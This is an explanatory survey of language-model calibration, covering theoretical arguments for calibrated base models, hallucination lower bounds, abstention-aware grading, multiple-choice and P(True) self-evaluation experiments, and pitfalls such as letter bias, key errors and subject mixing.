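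One conjecture is that base models are nearly loss-optimal for every adjustment that is easy for them to learn. This assumes that if an easy change could have lowered the loss, training would already have made it. Nakkiran and colleagues find the conjecture plausible because it doesn't require the model to be near the best possible predictor. They also cite a proof that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves nothing to gain from those adjustments. But the proof assumes the minimisation succeeds. Training might not capture a gain as small as the 0.023 nats per question in the example, especially since questions of any one kind are a tiny part of the training text.

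The other conjecture concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it must start adjusting at the first token, before the answer exists. Let $g_i$ be the probability, given the first $i$ tokens, that the finished answer will belong to the top class. The adjusted probability of the next token is then

$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl(1 - g_i + g_i\,e^{\tau}\bigr)$$

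In the example, $e^\tau$ is 0.64 (6/7 divided by 4/3). If the top class is Canberra, the first token "Can" almost always leads to it, so the weight of "Can" is multiplied by 0.64. The weight of "Syd" stays the same. An answer that starts with "The" might name Canberra 60% of the time, which gives a factor of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.79. To apply that factor, the model needs to predict at "The" how likely its answer is to name Canberra.

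Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from the original ones and these forecasts. A model that has the forecasts can therefore represent the adjustment easily. It is still a conjecture that the adjustment is also easy to learn.

The resulting condition for calibration is that the model can predict, before it starts to write, how its answers will be distributed across meanings. It doesn't have to identify the correct answer. Researchers can test this condition by training a small add-on to the network to predict the final answer class directly from the question, then measuring how far its predictions are from the distribution of the model's actual answers. The test needs no answer key, but it is a heuristic because it only checks the forecast before the first token, while the theorem involves a forecast after every token.

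### What to expect from base models, reinforcement learning and reasoning

The first prediction is that base models will have calibrated semantic confidence when they answer directly. They can usually predict what kind of answer they will give to a simple question before the wording is settled, so answering in one word or in a full sentence should make little difference to their calibration. Model size and accuracy have no explicit role in the theory, so a small model that gets most questions wrong can be calibrated, as long as its confidence is low.

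Reinforcement learning, by contrast, may break calibration, because it maximises a reward instead of minimising a proper loss. Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and on each question its preferred answer has a 60% chance of being correct and the only alternative has 40%. If it gives the preferred answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

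The expected reward is highest at $p = 1$, while calibration requires $p = 0.6$, so the reward favours overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning must damage calibration, but their reason for expecting calibration no longer holds. They also don't expect calibration from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning on example answers uses cross-entropy loss, so the theory still applies to it.

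The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model uses chain of thought, writing out its reasoning before the final answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the work, so the reasoning helps but the model fails the condition for calibration. The theory doesn't determine whether the resulting error will be overconfidence or underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that their sampling experiments largely supported all three predictions, and they acknowledge that earlier researchers had made versions of each.

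### Why a calibrated base model asserts falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often a calibrated model must generate false statements about arbitrary facts. These are facts that no rule connects to other facts, such as who ate what for lunch on a particular day. The proof concerns generation without a prompt and assumes that the training text contains no errors.

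Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability $z$ have an average frequency of $z$ in naturally occurring text, though some may be more common than that and others may never occur. They argue that calibration over tokens would mean little, because a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is naturally calibrated in that sense but writes mostly gibberish.

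Their argument begins with the facts missing from the training text. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next fact someone writes down is one of these. The standard estimate of it, from work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the fraction of facts in the training text that appear exactly once. A calibrated model has to give about this much probability to statements it never saw. It can't tell which of those are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

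If half of the posts about lunches appear only once, about half of the statements the model generates about lunches will be false. The argument doesn't apply to facts that appear many times or that follow rules, like arithmetic. Most published articles are mentioned repeatedly, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references must have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general result by comparing generation with judgement. They divide all plausible texts into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. The judge's task is to tell them apart in an equal mixture, half valid texts from the training distribution $p$ and half errors picked uniformly at random. They turn a language model $\hat p$ into a judge by accepting every text to which it gives a probability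 above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of texts it misjudges (for "Is-It-Valid"), then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of accepted texts.

The proof is short. Because the mixture is half and half, $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of valid texts that the judge rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts:

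- The model gives each accepted error a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the share of errors accepted is at most the model's total probability on accepted errors.
- The share of valid texts rejected is at most the model's total probability on rejected texts plus $\delta$. Part of that probability is on rejected valid texts, but each of them has at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they have at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest is on rejected errors.

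Adding the two and rearranging gives the bound.

For example, suppose people write about the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, always in the same format, and the training text covers 800 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A calibrated model gives each of the 800 known birthdays a probability of 0.001. It spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200 people, at about 0.0000027 each, which is just below the threshold of 1/364,000. As a judge, it rejects all the false statements and the 200 true ones missing from the training text, so it misjudges 10% of the mixture. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is 0.2 − 0.003 = 0.197, and the model generates false birthdays 19.9% of the time.

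Now suppose a second model memorises the 800 known birthdays and states each with probability 1/800. It never states a false birthday. All of its probability is on accepted texts, compared with 0.8 for the training distribution, so $\delta$ is 0.2 and the bound allows an error rate of zero. However, the model's expected loss in training is infinite, because it gives a probability of 0 to true statements about the other 200 people.

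The quantity $\delta$ is a weak measure of calibration because it only compares two totals at a single threshold. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues note that it is weaker than expected calibration error. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a $\delta$ of 0. They expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining, by the same kind of loss argument as before. If we multiply the probability of every accepted text by a factor $s$ and rescale, the slope of the loss at $s = 1$ has size $\delta$, so a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by changing $s$ slightly.

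They also extend Kalai and Vempala's result to models that respond to prompts and sometimes answer "I don't know". If $\text{sr}$ is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an actual answer, divided by the number of training examples $N$, then with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, which is 364 if all the prompts ask for birthdays. If $\text{sr}$ is 0.20 and $\delta$ is 0, the error rate is at least 0.18 with a hundred million examples and at least 0.08 with a million.

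Some errors come from the limits of the model itself rather than from missing facts or miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the model predicts the next word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time, whatever its $\delta$ is.

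### A model can write a falsehood and still recognise it

This bound links production to self-evaluation, because it implies that a model that rarely generates errors and has a small $\delta$ must be good at telling valid texts from random errors. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can be good at telling them apart and still generate many errors. The calibrated model in the birthday example states a false birthday about 20% of the time, but every false one can be identified from its probability, since the model assigns 0.001 to each birthday it has seen and 0.0000027 to each guess. Kadavath and colleagues, among others, found that models can often recognise their own hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about this finding, saying they would expect even a superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal were to predict text.

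A model could therefore produce many wrong answers and still grade them well. But the theorem doesn't prove that its grades will be calibrated, because the theorem's judge differs from P(True). The judge applies a threshold to the probability of generating the text. That works for birthdays in a fixed format, but a true claim that can be phrased many ways could fall below the threshold in every phrasing. The judge is also tested on errors picked at random, while in self-evaluation the model grades its own errors, which are probably harder to spot.

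The loss argument only applies to prompts that resemble the training text. Ordinary text often contains exam questions with lettered options, but it rarely contains a model's answer followed by a lettered question about whether that answer is true. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect calibration in evaluation than in self-evaluation with P(True), even though the P(True) verdict is a single token and the model doesn't have to forecast a long answer.

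### Objections, and the option to abstain

*Innovation* (2026), which derives further lower bounds on hallucination, points out that the error term in one version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem grows with the number of training examples $n$. The bound becomes vacuous once $n$ exceeds $|U|/K - 1$, where $|U|$ is the number of statements absent from the training text and $K$ limits the number of facts. In the birthday example, that would happen after about 360 training examples. Kalai and Vempala can remove the dependence on $n$, but only by assuming more about how probable the various unseen facts are.

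Another objection is that a model could decline to answer. Kalai and Vempala's original setup doesn't allow this, though they warned against concluding from their result that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues agree that a model can avoid it, and describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, also says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But under the theorem's assumptions, a model can't avoid errors about unlearnable facts while keeping $\delta$ small. This holds even if the training text includes some "I don't know" answers, since the later version of the theorem allows for them.

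*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, concludes that models trained to be good assistants should be poorly calibrated, because they should not hallucinate. This is calibration in the theorem's sense, where a model is miscalibrated if its output differs from the training text in a particular way. The model that stated only the 800 birthdays it had memorised was miscalibrated in this sense, even though everything it said was true. The conclusion is compatible with the idea that honesty requires calibration, if that means giving well-calibrated confidences when asked. A model that says "I don't know" more often than its training text does can do this and still have a large $\delta$.

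Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models for the fact that models don't abstain more. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both errors and abstentions earn 0, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining, and better if there is any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use grading of this kind. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. With a probability $q$ of being correct, the expected score for answering is

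$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $q > t$. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. They call a model *behaviourally calibrated* if it answers when its chance of being correct is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. Researchers can check this from its answers at several thresholds, without reading any log probabilities or counting paraphrases.

In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on 4,326 factual questions with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. The researchers also tested a remedy in which the model writes two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, with no stated penalty, it reduced both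 errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the scoring, a version of the remedy improved scores at every penalty, including zero.

### Where the guarantees stop

Nakkiran and colleagues' argument covers only a model tested on the distribution it learned from. No base model learns only from trivia questions or school mathematics, so they assume that the training text is broad enough for the model to behave as if it had been trained on each of these alone. They expect this assumption to fail for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the answers people usually write differ from the correct ones. The same mismatch can lead a text predictor to name Sydney as Australia's capital.

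Good calibration over the whole training distribution doesn't guarantee good calibration on any one dataset. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on two equally large question sets, and is right on 60% of the first and 80% of the second. It is perfectly calibrated over both sets together, but off by 0.1 on each. It could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on the first set and raising it on the second, provided it can tell which set a question comes from. Nakkiran and colleagues think models usually can, because common test sets look so different. Separating easy questions from deceptively hard ones within a single set would be much harder.

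The theory also covers only the confidence in the most common answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers at once would take a family of adjustments too large for a model to learn. The theory concerns the probabilities at temperature 1, which the training loss uses, so it gives no reason to expect calibration at any other temperature.

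## Tests against a dataset with known answers

The loss argument applies most directly to exam questions with lettered options. These questions are also easy to grade in large numbers, because a program can compare the model's letter with the answer key.

### From a question to a calibration error

A typical test has five steps:

1. The researchers write a prompt with the question and its lettered options, ending where the answer letter should come. They often put a few solved examples first.
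2. They read the probability that the model gives to each letter as the next token.
3. They *renormalise*, dividing each letter's probability by the sum for all the letters, so that the results add up to 1.
4. They take the most probable letter as the model's answer and its probability as the model's confidence.
5. They repeat this for thousands of questions, bin the answers by confidence and compute the ECE, counting an answer as correct if its letter matches the key.

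The third step is necessary because the model also gives probability to tokens other than the answer letters. Suppose the letters for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne get probabilities of 0.35, 0.125 and 0.025. These add up to 0.50, and the other half goes to tokens such as a line break or "The". After renormalisation, the three probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found that the missing half of the probability mostly showed how well the model understood the format. They had thought it might reflect general uncertainty. With a prompt that included detailed instructions, base models gave the letters an average total of 0.24, and instruction-tuned models (trained to follow instructions) gave them 0.99. With a plainer prompt and the same questions, the totals were 0.59 for base models and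 0.36 for instruction-tuned models. Renormalising clearly improved the calibration of a base model from Mistral.

Researchers have to decide which token counts as the answer letter, since "A" and "A" with a space in front are different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two choices in 15 models on MMLU, a widely used test with four-option questions from 57 subjects.

### Scoring whole answers instead of letters

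An older method hides the options from the model and compares the probabilities of the full answer strings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) is named after a flaw in this method. Different wordings of a correct answer compete for the same probability, so a rare wording can lose to a wrong answer with a common name. One question in the paper asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A language model is likely to give a high probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed, and this leaves less for "whirlpool bath".

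Renormalising makes the problem worse. Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.60, "puddle" 0.03 and "whirlpool bath" 0.01. If the only options are "puddle" and "whirlpool bath", renormalising gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The model then seems 75% confident in "puddle", although it gave a total of 0.61 to answers with the right idea.

As a remedy, Holtzman and colleagues divide the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". This favours answers that the question makes much more likely than usual, even if they are rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, the method raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another. The ratio can exceed 1, so it can't be used as a confidence without conversion.

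Showing the model the options mostly solves the problem. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) derived a test for whether competition could have changed a prediction. If the listed answers have a total probability of $m$, their unlisted synonyms can have at most $1-m$. When this is less than the gap between the top two options, adding the synonyms' probability could not change which option is top. For example, if the top two have 0.55 and 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could raise the second to at most 0.45. When the researchers showed the options and at least one solved example, competition could not have affected most predictions.

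The same change made some models less accurate, including OPT 30B and one of the smaller GPT-3 models. Visible options therefore make the probabilities easier to interpret but don't necessarily improve accuracy. They may not be enough for good calibration either, since Kadavath and colleagues found worse calibration when the model could see the options but had to write out the whole answer instead of a letter.

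### The 2022 result and its exceptions

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, along with MMLU, TruthfulQA, QuALITY (questions about long passages) and LogiQA (logic problems). Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. The largest models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, which was difficult for them. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks.

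That lack of correlation fits the theory, which gives accuracy no explicit role. The improvement with size is less expected. Perhaps small models are still learning to handle the lettered format and so can't yet easily correct their confidence within it. The benefit of solved examples is consistent with this explanation, since five examples demonstrate a format but convey very few facts.

The TruthfulQA result is also surprising, because the theory gives no reason to expect calibration on common misconceptions. One possible explanation is that lettered options usually appear in exams and quizzes, where the letter that follows is mostly the correct answer. If so, the format lowers the probability that the model assigns to the misconception.

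Kadavath and colleagues also report exceptions to these results. Calibration was fairly bad on some individual BIG-Bench tasks with many questions. It also got worse when they replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", and accuracy on MMLU dropped a great deal. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help.

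The change matters because ordinary multiple choice only requires the model to compare the options with each other. Suppose the options are Sydney, Melbourne and "none of the above", and the model's exponentials for the two cities are still 5 and 1. If it ignores the third option, it gives Sydney 5/6, or 0.83. To do better, it has to judge that Sydney is wrong, not just that it is a better answer than Melbourne. Good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't show that a model can do this.

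Kadavath and colleagues tested such separate judgements more directly with true/false questions. For each BIG-Bench question, they took the correct answer and a random wrong one, and asked in separate prompts whether each was true. Encouragingly for self-evaluation, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

However, the result depends on the proportion of true statements, which is exactly half in a set built this way. Suppose the model gives 100 statements a probability of 0.80, and 80 of them are true. If the questions had four options and the researchers had included all three wrong answers instead of one, the same 80 true statements would be grouped with about 60 false ones instead of 20. Only 57% of the group would be true, so the model would look overconfident even though its probabilities had not changed.

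### Later measurements on open models

Recent calibration results vary widely, even among accurate models. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test in which Llama-3.1-70B had an accuracy of 95.7% and an ECE of 0.123. Its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, had almost the same accuracy, 95.0%, but an ECE of only 0.039.

Most of the ECE of 0.123 must come from underconfidence, assuming it counts only the chosen options, as is usual. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can add at most 0.043 to the ECE of a model that is right 95.7% of the time. The other 0.080 or more must come from bins where the model was right more often than its confidence implied. In a clinic, underconfidence would waste reviewers' time on correct answers, which is less dangerous than letting wrong ones through.

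Calibration also varies with the type of question. Müller and colleagues tested models from five providers on 25,316 questions and found much higher ECE on mathematical word problems and expert-level science questions than on MMLU. This seems inconsistent with the good calibration on LogiQA in 2022. Part of the difference may come from the models, since many of the newer ones had been through post-training, which often puts nearly all the probability on one letter. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-4's calibration was worse after post-training.

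The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models in this study is also not quite even. The researchers presented their main results with the prompt that worked best on average, although base models gave the answer letters a probability of only 0.24 with that prompt. Google's base model Gemma 3 27B never had an answer letter among its 20 most probable tokens with any of the four prompts. The researchers then restricted the output to the four letters, which produces a confidence for every question whether or not the model has understood the task. They acknowledge that this confidence is unreliable when the model has not understood the task.

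Some miscalibration is easy to correct. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.266 for a chat version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on medical exam questions. Choosing a temperature using the answer key reduced this to 0.018, and the paper's own method, which needs no answer key, reduced it to 0.017. By contrast, in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), adjusting the temperature only lowered Llama-3.1-70B's ECE on a multilingual version of MMLU from 0.235 to 0.226. The model's AUROC was also only 0.65, which changing the temperature was unlikely to fix.

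### How confidence changes inside the network

A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into logits. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied this conversion after every layer to see which letter the model would choose if it stopped there, and how confident it would be.

Phi-2 is a small open model whose last layer is layer 31. Its accuracy on MMLU stayed near chance until about layer 22 and levelled off by layer 26, but its ECE kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell. The last few layers therefore reduced the model's overconfidence while hardly changing its answers. Joshi and colleagues found similar trends in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

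They then averaged the directions in which the last three layers had changed the model's internal state, and pushed the state a little further in the average direction. This lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked for other MMLU subjects and for TruthfulQA. However, the direction from Phi-2 did not work in Mistral or Llama 2.

This is roughly what we would expect if Błasiok and colleagues are right that a few extra layers are enough for a network to correct its own confidence. But the evidence is only suggestive. Training fitted the final conversion to the last layer, so applying it to layer 28 may cause some of the overconfidence measured there. The pattern is also clearest on tests of knowledge. On reasoning tests, accuracy rises gradually, which makes a separate correction of confidence hard to see.

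*Beyond the Final Layer* reports results that conflict with those of Joshi and colleagues. On the multilingual questions, confidence read from the best intermediate layer of Llama-3.1-70B had an ECE of 0.163 and an AUROC of 0.85, both better than the scores for the usual last-layer confidence. The late layers seem to have lost information about which answers were correct. The languages may explain part of the conflict, since calibration was consistently better in English than in other languages.

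### Preferences for letters, and answers that change in writing

Models may prefer a certain letter or position whatever the option says. Suppose a model adds 1 to the logit of whichever option is labelled A, which multiplies that option's exponential by 2.72. In the Australian example, the exponentials are otherwise 14 for Canberra, 5 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne. The probability of Canberra then depends on which city comes first:

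| Option labelled A | Probability of Canberra |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.86 |
| Melbourne | 0.64 |
| Sydney | 0.49 |

Joshi and colleagues randomised the order of the options, which stops a preference for A from favouring the right answer across the whole dataset. Each question still appears in only one order, so the model's confidence on that question may be far too high or too low. Averaging over the three orders would give 0.67, close to the unbiased 0.70, but would require three times as many prompts.

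An ECE based only on the chosen answers can miss this bias, because overconfidence in A may cancel out underconfidence in D. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter standard, *classwise calibration*, which applies to each letter separately:

$$\mathbb{P}(y = j \mid \hat p_j(x) = q) = q$$

Here $y$ is the correct letter and $\hat p_j(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to letter $j$ on question $x$. For example, D should be correct on 30% of the questions where the model gives it a probability of 0.30. Kadavath and colleagues ran this kind of check on option D after replacing it with "none of the above".

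The most probable letter also may not be the answer the model gives when it writes freely. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the first token's probabilities were a very poor guide to the written answers of instruction-tuned models. The probabilities also changed more with the wording of the prompt than the written answers did, and were more biased towards particular options. The mismatch is especially concerning for sensitive questions, which a model may decline to answer. If its reply would begin with "I'm sorry", the letters share the remaining probability, and renormalisation turns that into a confident choice. With the least successful prompt in Müller and colleagues' study, reasoning models gave the letters a total probability of only 0.002 on average. Scaling that total up to 1 multiplies each letter's probability by about 450.

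*Look at the Text* (2024) similarly reports that written answers held up better than first-token choices when researchers altered the questions. The two were about equally robust in only one of the models tested, a Mistral model, whose first token matched its written answer. The first token is probably a fair measure for a base model that has just seen several solved examples ending in a letter, but for an assistant it may measure the calibration of a choice that users never see.

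### Errors in the key and questions seen in training

The test treats the answer key as the truth. Suppose a fraction $e$ of a four-option test has the wrong letter in its key, chosen at random from the three incorrect ones, and that a model is perfectly calibrated about the real answers. When its confidence is $c$, the share of its answers that match the key is

$$c(1-e) + (1-c)\,\frac{e}{3}$$

which is lower than $c$ by $e(4c-1)/3$. With 5% of the labels wrong, the model seems overconfident by 0.047 at a confidence of 0.95, by 0.017 at 0.50, and not at all at 0.25. Wrong labels thus do most damage where the model is most confident. Mislabelled questions would also produce overconfidence near 0 and 1 on true/false tests, so part of what Kadavath and colleagues saw there may not be the model's fault.

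Errors in an answer key can be systematic. If the key repeats a popular misconception that the model has also learned, the model's mistake counts as correct and its confidence seems justified.

Questions that the model saw in training can make it look better calibrated than it is on new questions. Suppose a test has 800 new questions, which a model answers with a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.60, and 200 that it has memorised, which it answers correctly with a confidence of 1. Its ECE is 0.20 on the new questions but 0.16 over the whole test. The calibration curve wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model is calibrated on the memorised questions, but the curve would be a less reliable guide to how the model will do on questions it hasn't seen. Memorisation can also hide wrong labels, because a model that has learned the answer key will confidently reproduce its errors.

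### Opposite errors in different subjects

Errors that cancel between two datasets can also cancel between subjects within a single test. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about law and 500 about biology, and its confidence is always either 0.80 or 0.50.

| Subject | Correct at confidence 0.80 | Correct at confidence 0.50 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 210 of 300 (0.70) | 80 of 200 (0.40) | 0.10 |
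| Biology | 270 of 300 (0.90) | 120 of 200 (0.60) | 0.10 |
| Both | 480 of 600 (0.80) | 200 of 400 (0.50) | 0.00 |

A lawyer who relied on the combined curve would expect 80% of the answers at 0.80 confidence to be correct, but only 70% would be. The combined result also depends on how many questions come from each subject. If 80% of the questions were about law, the accuracy at the two confidence levels would be 0.74 and 0.44, and the ECE would be 0.06. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) mentions a change in the mix of MMLU subjects as a kind of shift that calibration methods may have to handle.

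*Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the link between uncertainty and correctness on MMLU can vary so widely between subjects within one model that the researchers analysed each subject separately. Averaging the subjects' ECEs also prevents the cancellation, and would give 0.10 in the example.

However, a subject's ECE is reliable only if the subject has enough questions. If 100 questions are split into ten equal bins, each bin's accuracy is computed from only ten answers. A perfectly calibrated model with an average confidence of around 0.70 would then have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. In the example, an ECE of about 0.1 is evidence of miscalibration because each bin holds 200 or 300 answers.

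## Experiments in which a model grades its own answers

P(True) lets researchers read the probabilities of two option labels even when a model has answered in its own words. They still need to know which answers are right, but only to check the model's grades.

### From a written answer to P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022 and sampled the answers to be graded at temperature 1. For the Australian question, the grading prompt would contain the question, the line "Proposed Answer: Canberra" and the words "Is the proposed answer:", followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". It would end with "The proposed answer is:", so that the next token should be an option label. Researchers read the probabilities of the two labels and usually normalise them:

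$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

If "(A)" has probability 0.48 and "(B)" has probability 0.12, P(True) is 0.48/0.60 = 0.80. To check the grades, the researchers compare each answer with a key, or run tests on it if it is a computer program.

The prompt doesn't identify the answer as the model's own. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models typically have no explicit way to distinguish text they wrote from text someone else wrote. "Self-evaluation" therefore means that the model generated the answer it grades, and doesn't imply that the model treats the answer as its own.

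### The 2022 results

The tests covered trivia questions (TriviaQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school mathematics problems with written reasoning (GSM8K) and short Python programs (HumanEval). They used the same base models as the multiple-choice tests.

Without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically lay close to 0.5, but the largest model still clearly gave higher values to correct answers than to incorrect ones. Adding 20 graded examples to the prompt made P(True) well calibrated but improved AUROC less.

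A possible explanation is that the examples showed how often such answers are correct. Some results that Kadavath and colleagues label "zero-shot" used a fixed prompt with six general examples, three true and three false. The 20 examples came from the dataset under test, so the share of true ones would have been closer to the model's real accuracy. If a model's P(True) values reflect a 50% rate of correct answers when the real rate is 20%, correcting them divides the odds of "true" by 4, so a P(True) of 0.60 (odds of 1.5) falls to 0.27 (odds of 0.375). Every value falls but the order stays the same, which improves calibration and leaves AUROC unchanged.

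Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size. The researchers concluded that larger models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. Calibration alone would be weaker evidence, because the smaller models got almost every answer wrong on some tasks and could be calibrated there just by giving every answer a very low P(True).

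Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them. This clearly improved its grading of short answers, but helped less with programs and mathematical solutions.

The samples show the model how often it gives the proposed answer. In the fixed prompt's six examples, the proposed answer is the most common sample in the three true cases and appears only once in the three false ones. A model could follow this pattern just by counting, and P(True) would then partly measure how consistent its answers are, as semantic confidence does. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, which may be why the samples were less useful for them.

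### Newer models

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, used a simpler prompt. They asked five open models whether their answers were correct, told them to reply only "Yes" or "No", and normalised the probabilities of those two words. They gave no examples. The results on TriviaQA were as follows, with the last column added for comparison:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE if confidence were always 1 |
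|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.542 | 0.829 | 0.255 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.730 | 0.859 | 0.181 | 0.270 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.534 | 0.775 | 0.411 | 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.720 | 0.814 | 0.231 | 0.280 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.605 | 0.748 | 0.315 | 0.395 |

The models ranked their answers fairly well, but their calibration was poor. Gemma 3 4B did only slightly better than a model that was certain of every answer. Qwen3 30B's low ECE on GSM8K, 0.026, is weak evidence that it evaluates its own answers well. It solved 96.4% of the problems, so a constant confidence of 1 would have had an ECE of 0.036.

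Most of the confidences were close to 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents only if the model's confidence in its first answer was below a threshold. With Qwen3 4B, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%. Fewer than 6% of the answers had a confidence between those values, so changing the threshold gave the user little control over how cautious the system was.

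Fine-tuning on examples of the tasks and of correct self-grading largely solved the problem. The same change in threshold then raised the share of lookups from 1.6% to 83.5%. On TriviaQA, ECE fell to 0.050 and AUROC rose to 0.908.

Xie and colleagues blame reinforcement learning for the extreme confidences, but their experiment does not isolate its effect, because Qwen3 4B had already been through reinforcement learning when they started. Further reinforcement learning lowered the model's average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.135, which they attribute to better accuracy.

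They also write that normalising consistently improves AUROC, but the effect varied widely. It raised Gemma 3 4B's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.520 to 0.775, while GLM-4's fell very slightly. Normalising probably matters most when a model gives much of its probability to words other than "Yes" and "No".

Large models don't necessarily grade themselves better than small ones. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared five models on TruthfulQA, MMLU and a set of medical exam questions, MedMCQA. The smallest, Ministral 3B, was much less accurate than GPT-4.1, but the AUROC of its P(True) was higher on two of the three sets:

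| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The researchers conclude that "calibration" stays largely stable across model sizes, but they measured AUROC, which assesses ranking rather than calibration. They also base this conclusion on the best of nine scores for each model and dataset. For GPT-OSS-120B, the best score was always a log probability from generating the answer, while its P(True) was no better than chance. This model normally reasons before it answers, so it may have produced its first token before evaluating the answer, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

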